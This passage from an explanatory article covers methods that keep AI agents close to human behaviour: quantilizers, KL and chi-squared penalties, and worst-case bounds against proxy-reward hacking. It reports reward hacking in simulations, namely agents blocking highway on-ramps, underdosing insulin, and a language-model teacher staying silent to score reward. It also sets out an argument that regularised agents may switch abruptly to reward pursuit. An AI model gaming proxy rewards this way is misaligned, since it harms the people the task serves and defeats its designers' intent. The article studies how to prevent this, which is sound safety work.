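where p is how often the agent would take the action, d is how often it occurs in the data and α is the weight. With α = 1, an action that the agent would take half the time but that makes up a tenth of the data loses 4. With the two shares reversed, the action gains 0.8. As d approaches zero, the reduction grows without limit.

The method scored 91 on recordings that mixed random and expert runs of a simulated walker, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level. The best earlier method scored 3. But *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that the method's performance fell as the share of random runs increased. This is probably because the penalty draws the agent towards whatever the data contain, good or bad.

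Newer work still uses both ideas. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes staying near recorded actions as a common strategy, because value estimates can rely on extrapolation. *Value-Guided Repulsion for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with a soft penalty, which permits some movement away from the data. *Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that lowering the value estimates can rank promising actions too low. According to *Sample-Efficient Policy Constraint Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Sample Filtering* (2025), lowering them is also usually less strict than constraining the policy, so researchers often combine the two. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that conservative estimates are still competitive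 on simulated locomotion.

All these methods deal with unfamiliar actions in familiar states. Kumar and colleagues point out that the agent may still meet unfamiliar states once it is in use, and training does not lower any values there directly.

### The quantilizer

An agent with accurate value estimates can still cause harm if its reward is wrong. Suppose the reward for pushing crates counts speed but not damage, so more force always increases the reward. This is a proxy reward, which only approximates what the designers want. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer for such cases, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the forces people use. It ranks the actions by the proxy reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

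This limits the expected harm, whatever form the harm takes. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution, and let c(a) be its harm, which the designers don't know but which is never negative. The proof takes three steps:

1. The quantilizer never picks an action outside the best fraction.
2. Inside that fraction, it picks each action with probability D(a)/q, because the probabilities there add up to q and have to add up to 1.
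3. No action is therefore more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution. Multiplying each probability by c(a) and adding up shows that the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution.

For forces, probability densities replace the probabilities. Suppose the forces people use to push crates follow a normal distribution with a mean of 20 N and a standard deviation of 5 N. The motor can push with up to 100 N.

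| Agent | Weakest push | Average push | Limit on expected harm, relative to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 20.0 N | 24.0 N | 2 times |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 26.4 N | 28.8 N | 10 times |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 31.6 N | 33.3 N | 100 times |
| Maximiser | 100 N | 100 N | None |

If crates break above 35 N, people break 0.135% of them, the quantilizer with q = 0.1 breaks ten times as many (1.35%), and the maximiser breaks them all. If the proxy rewarded saving energy instead, the maximiser would not push at all, while this quantilizer would push with 11.2 N on average. The quantilizer stays near the normal range whether the proxy favours high or low force, so the designer doesn't have to assume that less force is safer.

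The quantilizer has to choose at random. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that with continuous actions, any exact force has zero probability under the base distribution. If an agent always pushes with exactly 28.8 N, no guarantee limits its expected harm, because all the harm could occur at that one value. In practice, harm rarely depends on such small differences in force. If harm is the same for all forces within half a newton of 28.8 N, which make up about 1.7% of human pushes, the expected harm is at most about 60 times the human level.

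Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated games with misleading rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, although its real task was to stay up and move ahead. The quantilizers did better at the real task than agents that maximised the reward in all three games. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation of the demonstrations in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

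The bound can also be worthless when normal practice does a lot of harm but even more good. Chemotherapy damages healthy cells, but it also treats the cancer. If the proxy ignores the benefit, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could do up to ten times the usual damage without treating the cancer. MIRI's summary mentions this problem and notes that quantilizers also behave poorly when they choose repeatedly.

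### Why the limit has to cover a whole run

If an agent makes 500 pushes and applies q = 0.1 to each one separately, it can make some sequences 10⁵⁰⁰ times as likely as people would, so the bound rules out nothing. This matters when harm depends on the combination of pushes. If the pushes are independent and each does its own harm, the total is still at most ten times the human level.

Suppose the floor under the crates can take any single push but cracks if the average of 500 pushes exceeds 25 N. If human pushes vary independently, their average over 500 pushes has a standard deviation of 0.22 N, so it almost never reaches 25 N. The agent's average is 28.8 N, so the agent cracks the floor every time.

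The agent should therefore rank whole runs and pick one from the best tenth. The effect depends on how human runs differ.

| Where the agent applies q = 0.1 | Average force | Limit on expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| To each push | 28.8 N | 10⁵⁰⁰ times |
| To whole runs, if people vary from push to push | 20.4 N | 10 times |
| To whole runs, if each person keeps to one force | 28.8 N | 10 times |

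In the middle row, the agent has to give up almost all of the extra force to keep the guarantee, because strong and weak pushes average out in every human run. If some people always push hard, the agent can imitate them. Carey's quantilizers do this by imitating the best of the recorded runs.

### Penalties on the distance from human practice

Designers more often use a penalty than a strict limit. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π/β) over the agent's actions, where π is the probability of an action under the agent's policy and β its probability under the base policy. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means m and m₀, the logarithm is

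[(x − m₀)² − (x − m)²] / (2σ²).

When x comes from the agent, the second square averages σ² and the first averages σ² + (m − m₀)². The divergence is therefore

KL = (m − m₀)² / (2σ²),

the squared shift in the mean over twice the variance. A shift from 20 to 28.8 N with σ = 5 N gives 1.55.

This is a squared penalty on magnitude, measured from what people do and in units of how much they vary (σ). If the proxy reward rises by k per newton and the penalty has weight w, the agent does best by pushing k·σ²/w newtons harder than people do. With k = 0.1 and w = 1, that is 2.5 N harder if σ is 5 N, but only 0.1 N harder if σ is 1 N. The agent therefore stays closest to human practice where people are most consistent.

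However, a low KL divergence does not rule out rare disasters. The chi-squared divergence averages π/β − 1 instead of log(π/β), so it rises much more when an agent favours actions that people rarely take. The table compares three limits, each of which a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would just meet. For each limit, it shows the highest probability that an agent could assign to a disaster with a one-in-a-million chance under the base policy.

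| Limit | Highest probability of the disaster |
|---|---|
| No outcome more than 10 times as likely | 0.001% |
| Chi-squared divergence of at most 9 | 0.3% |
| KL divergence of at most 2.3 | 20% |

### Glucose, traffic and pandemics

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, tested such penalties in simulations where the proxy reward is reasonable under normal behaviour but fails when an agent maximises it. In the traffic simulation, the agent controls a few cars among human drivers and is rewarded for a high average speed. The agent learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while the cars on the ramps never moved. In the glucose simulation, the proxy gives more weight to the cost of insulin than to the patient's health. In the pandemic simulation, the agent sets the level of restrictions, and the proxy leaves out their political downsides.

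The table compares the true reward under penalties on differences in actions and penalties on differences in occupancy, which is how often the agent encounters each situation and what it does there. Values closer to zero are better. Each figure is the median of five training runs, with the penalty weight that worked best.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
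| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Penalty on actions (KL) | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Penalty on actions (chi-squared) | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Penalty on situations and actions (KL) | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 |
| Penalty on situations and actions (chi-squared) | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward, no penalty | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

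With a penalty on actions alone, the agents did no better than the base policy in the glucose and pandemic tasks. A chi-squared penalty on situations as well as actions closed about 85% of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward for glucose and traffic, but only 11% for the pandemic. The choice of penalty made less difference in traffic, where a chi-squared penalty on situations alone (−2.18) was barely better than the base policy.

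The glucose result came from small differences in dose. The agent gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy, so each dose looked normal, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. Suppose the base policy's infusion rate varies independently from hour to hour with a standard deviation of 1 unit an hour, and the agent gives 0.2 units less each hour. The KL divergence is only 0.02 per decision, but after 500 hours the shortfall adds up to 100 units, while the standard deviation of the base policy's total is only about 22 units. A penalty on occupancy can detect this because the base policy rarely produces glucose levels in that range.

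Laidlaw and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the true reward. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, G the improvement in the proxy, and χ² the chi-squared divergence between the occupancies. With both rewards measured in standard deviations under the base policy, the improvement in the true reward is at least

(G − √((1 − r²)·χ²)) / r.

To measure how far the agent diverges from the base policy, a network learns to distinguish the agent's situations and actions from those of the base policy. The more easily the network can tell them apart, the larger the penalty.

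### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, extended this work. Their agent maximises its result under the worst true reward that still has the correlation r with the proxy. The resulting bound on the improvement is

r·G − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − G²).

The examples below are for r = 0.8 and a proxy improvement of one standard deviation.

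| Chi-squared divergence | Guaranteed improvement, Laidlaw and colleagues | Guaranteed improvement, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −0.24 |

The newer bound is much better only when nearly all of the agent's departure from the base policy goes into raising the proxy. When the divergence reaches 4, neither bound guarantees any improvement, although the proxy has improved just as much.

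In the simulations, the worst-case method did better than the earlier one under the worst plausible reward and remained competitive under the true reward. Liu and colleagues note that Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the penalty weight, which designers normally can't do. Liu and colleagues instead choose r by the worst-case result, but acknowledge that there is no principled method for choosing it.

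Both bounds require the agent to stay within situations that the base policy visits. In any other situation, the true reward could be arbitrarily bad, whatever the correlation. In some tests, agents trained with the earlier method still entered such situations because the network that measures divergence had not trained for long enough. More training reduced these visits. The network detected none in the pandemic and glucose simulations, but Liu and colleagues warn that it may have missed rare ones.

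### Why imitation constrains least in new situations

In a new situation nobody knows what people would do, so the base policy has to be a prediction. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that staying close to such a prediction may offer little protection.

The formula for normal distributions already shows the problem. Suppose a model trained on human pushes predicts 20 N for ordinary crates, with a standard deviation of 5 N. For a strange container, the standard deviation correctly widens to 15 N. With the same proxy and penalty weight as before, the best shift grows from 2.5 to 22.5 N. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would push with about 46 N on average. Both agents push harder as uncertainty grows, while the cautious controller pushes less, because a wider prediction counts a larger range of forces as typical.

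An overconfident model that kept the standard deviation at 5 N would restrain the agent more. But it would hold the agent to forces that suit ordinary crates, and people might handle the strange container much more gently.

Cohen and colleagues prove a more general result for an idealised imitator that considers every possible computer program as a model of the people it observes, giving shorter programs more weight. For each program that fits the data, a slightly longer one behaves identically until some event that has never happened, then pursues reward. Data from before the event can't count against the longer program. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the imitator gives the switch to pursuing reward a probability of about one in a million. An agent that always makes the switch adds about 14 nats to its KL divergence from the imitator, however long it acts afterwards.

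More data hardly helps, because there is always another simple event that has not yet happened. The argument also assumes that near-maximal reward is harmful and that the agent is capable enough to achieve it.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this with a language model, Mixtral, acting as a teacher. It earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive, and its total KL divergence from the original model was limited to 10 or 20 per conversation. With a limit of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came in the first few messages, after which the original model was also likely to continue with silence. A second language model rated the original teacher better in 89% of comparisons.

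A limit of 10 allows an agent to settle on behaviour with a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing, so the agent was probably further from real people than from the model of them. They did not test continuous actions, but if a robot's imitator had learned that strong pushes tend to follow strong pushes, the robot could similarly switch to full force once and then continue.

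### Replies and remedies

The proof concerns an ideal imitator that nobody can build, and real networks may generalise differently. Cohen and colleagues accept this, and say today's systems are too weak for their experiment to confirm the theory directly. But they argue that a problem affecting such a careful reasoner is still a reason to worry about machine learning systems as they become more careful.

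A stricter measure of distance also reduces the danger of a sudden switch. A quantilizer that applies q = 0.1 to whole runs can raise a one-in-a-million chance to at most one in 100,000. This limit doesn't help if the imitator assigns harmful actions a fairly high probability. If an unfamiliar kind of crate breaks above 25 N and people would still use their normal forces, they would break 16% of these crates, while the quantilizer would break all of them.

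Cohen and colleagues propose a different imitator, from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). It keeps several plausible models of what people would do and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. If one of the models correctly describes the real people, staying close to this imitator is at least as strict as staying close to the people.

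For continuous actions, the imitator would use the lower of the models' probability curves at each force. Suppose two models remain, both with a standard deviation of 5 N. If they predict means of 20 and 25 N, the curves overlap by 62%, so the imitator acts 62% of the time and otherwise asks. If they predict means of 20 and 40 N, it acts only 5% of the time. Greater uncertainty leads to more questions instead of stronger pushes, and the theory shows that the questions become rarer over time.

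Nobody has found a practical way to build this imitator. Several trained networks could stand in for the plausible models, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend using them where a catastrophe is possible, because the networks may all miss the same possibility. Asking also takes time, so a drone in flight needs a safe way to wait for the answer.

A safety filter can enforce a fixed cap on force that doesn't depend on the imitator. If no recorded push exceeded 40 N, a designer could set the cap there, and the agent could not push harder even if the imitator's prediction were wide. But the cap is based on pushes on familiar objects, so it may be too high for a fragile object and too low to move an unusually heavy crate that is blocking someone's way out.
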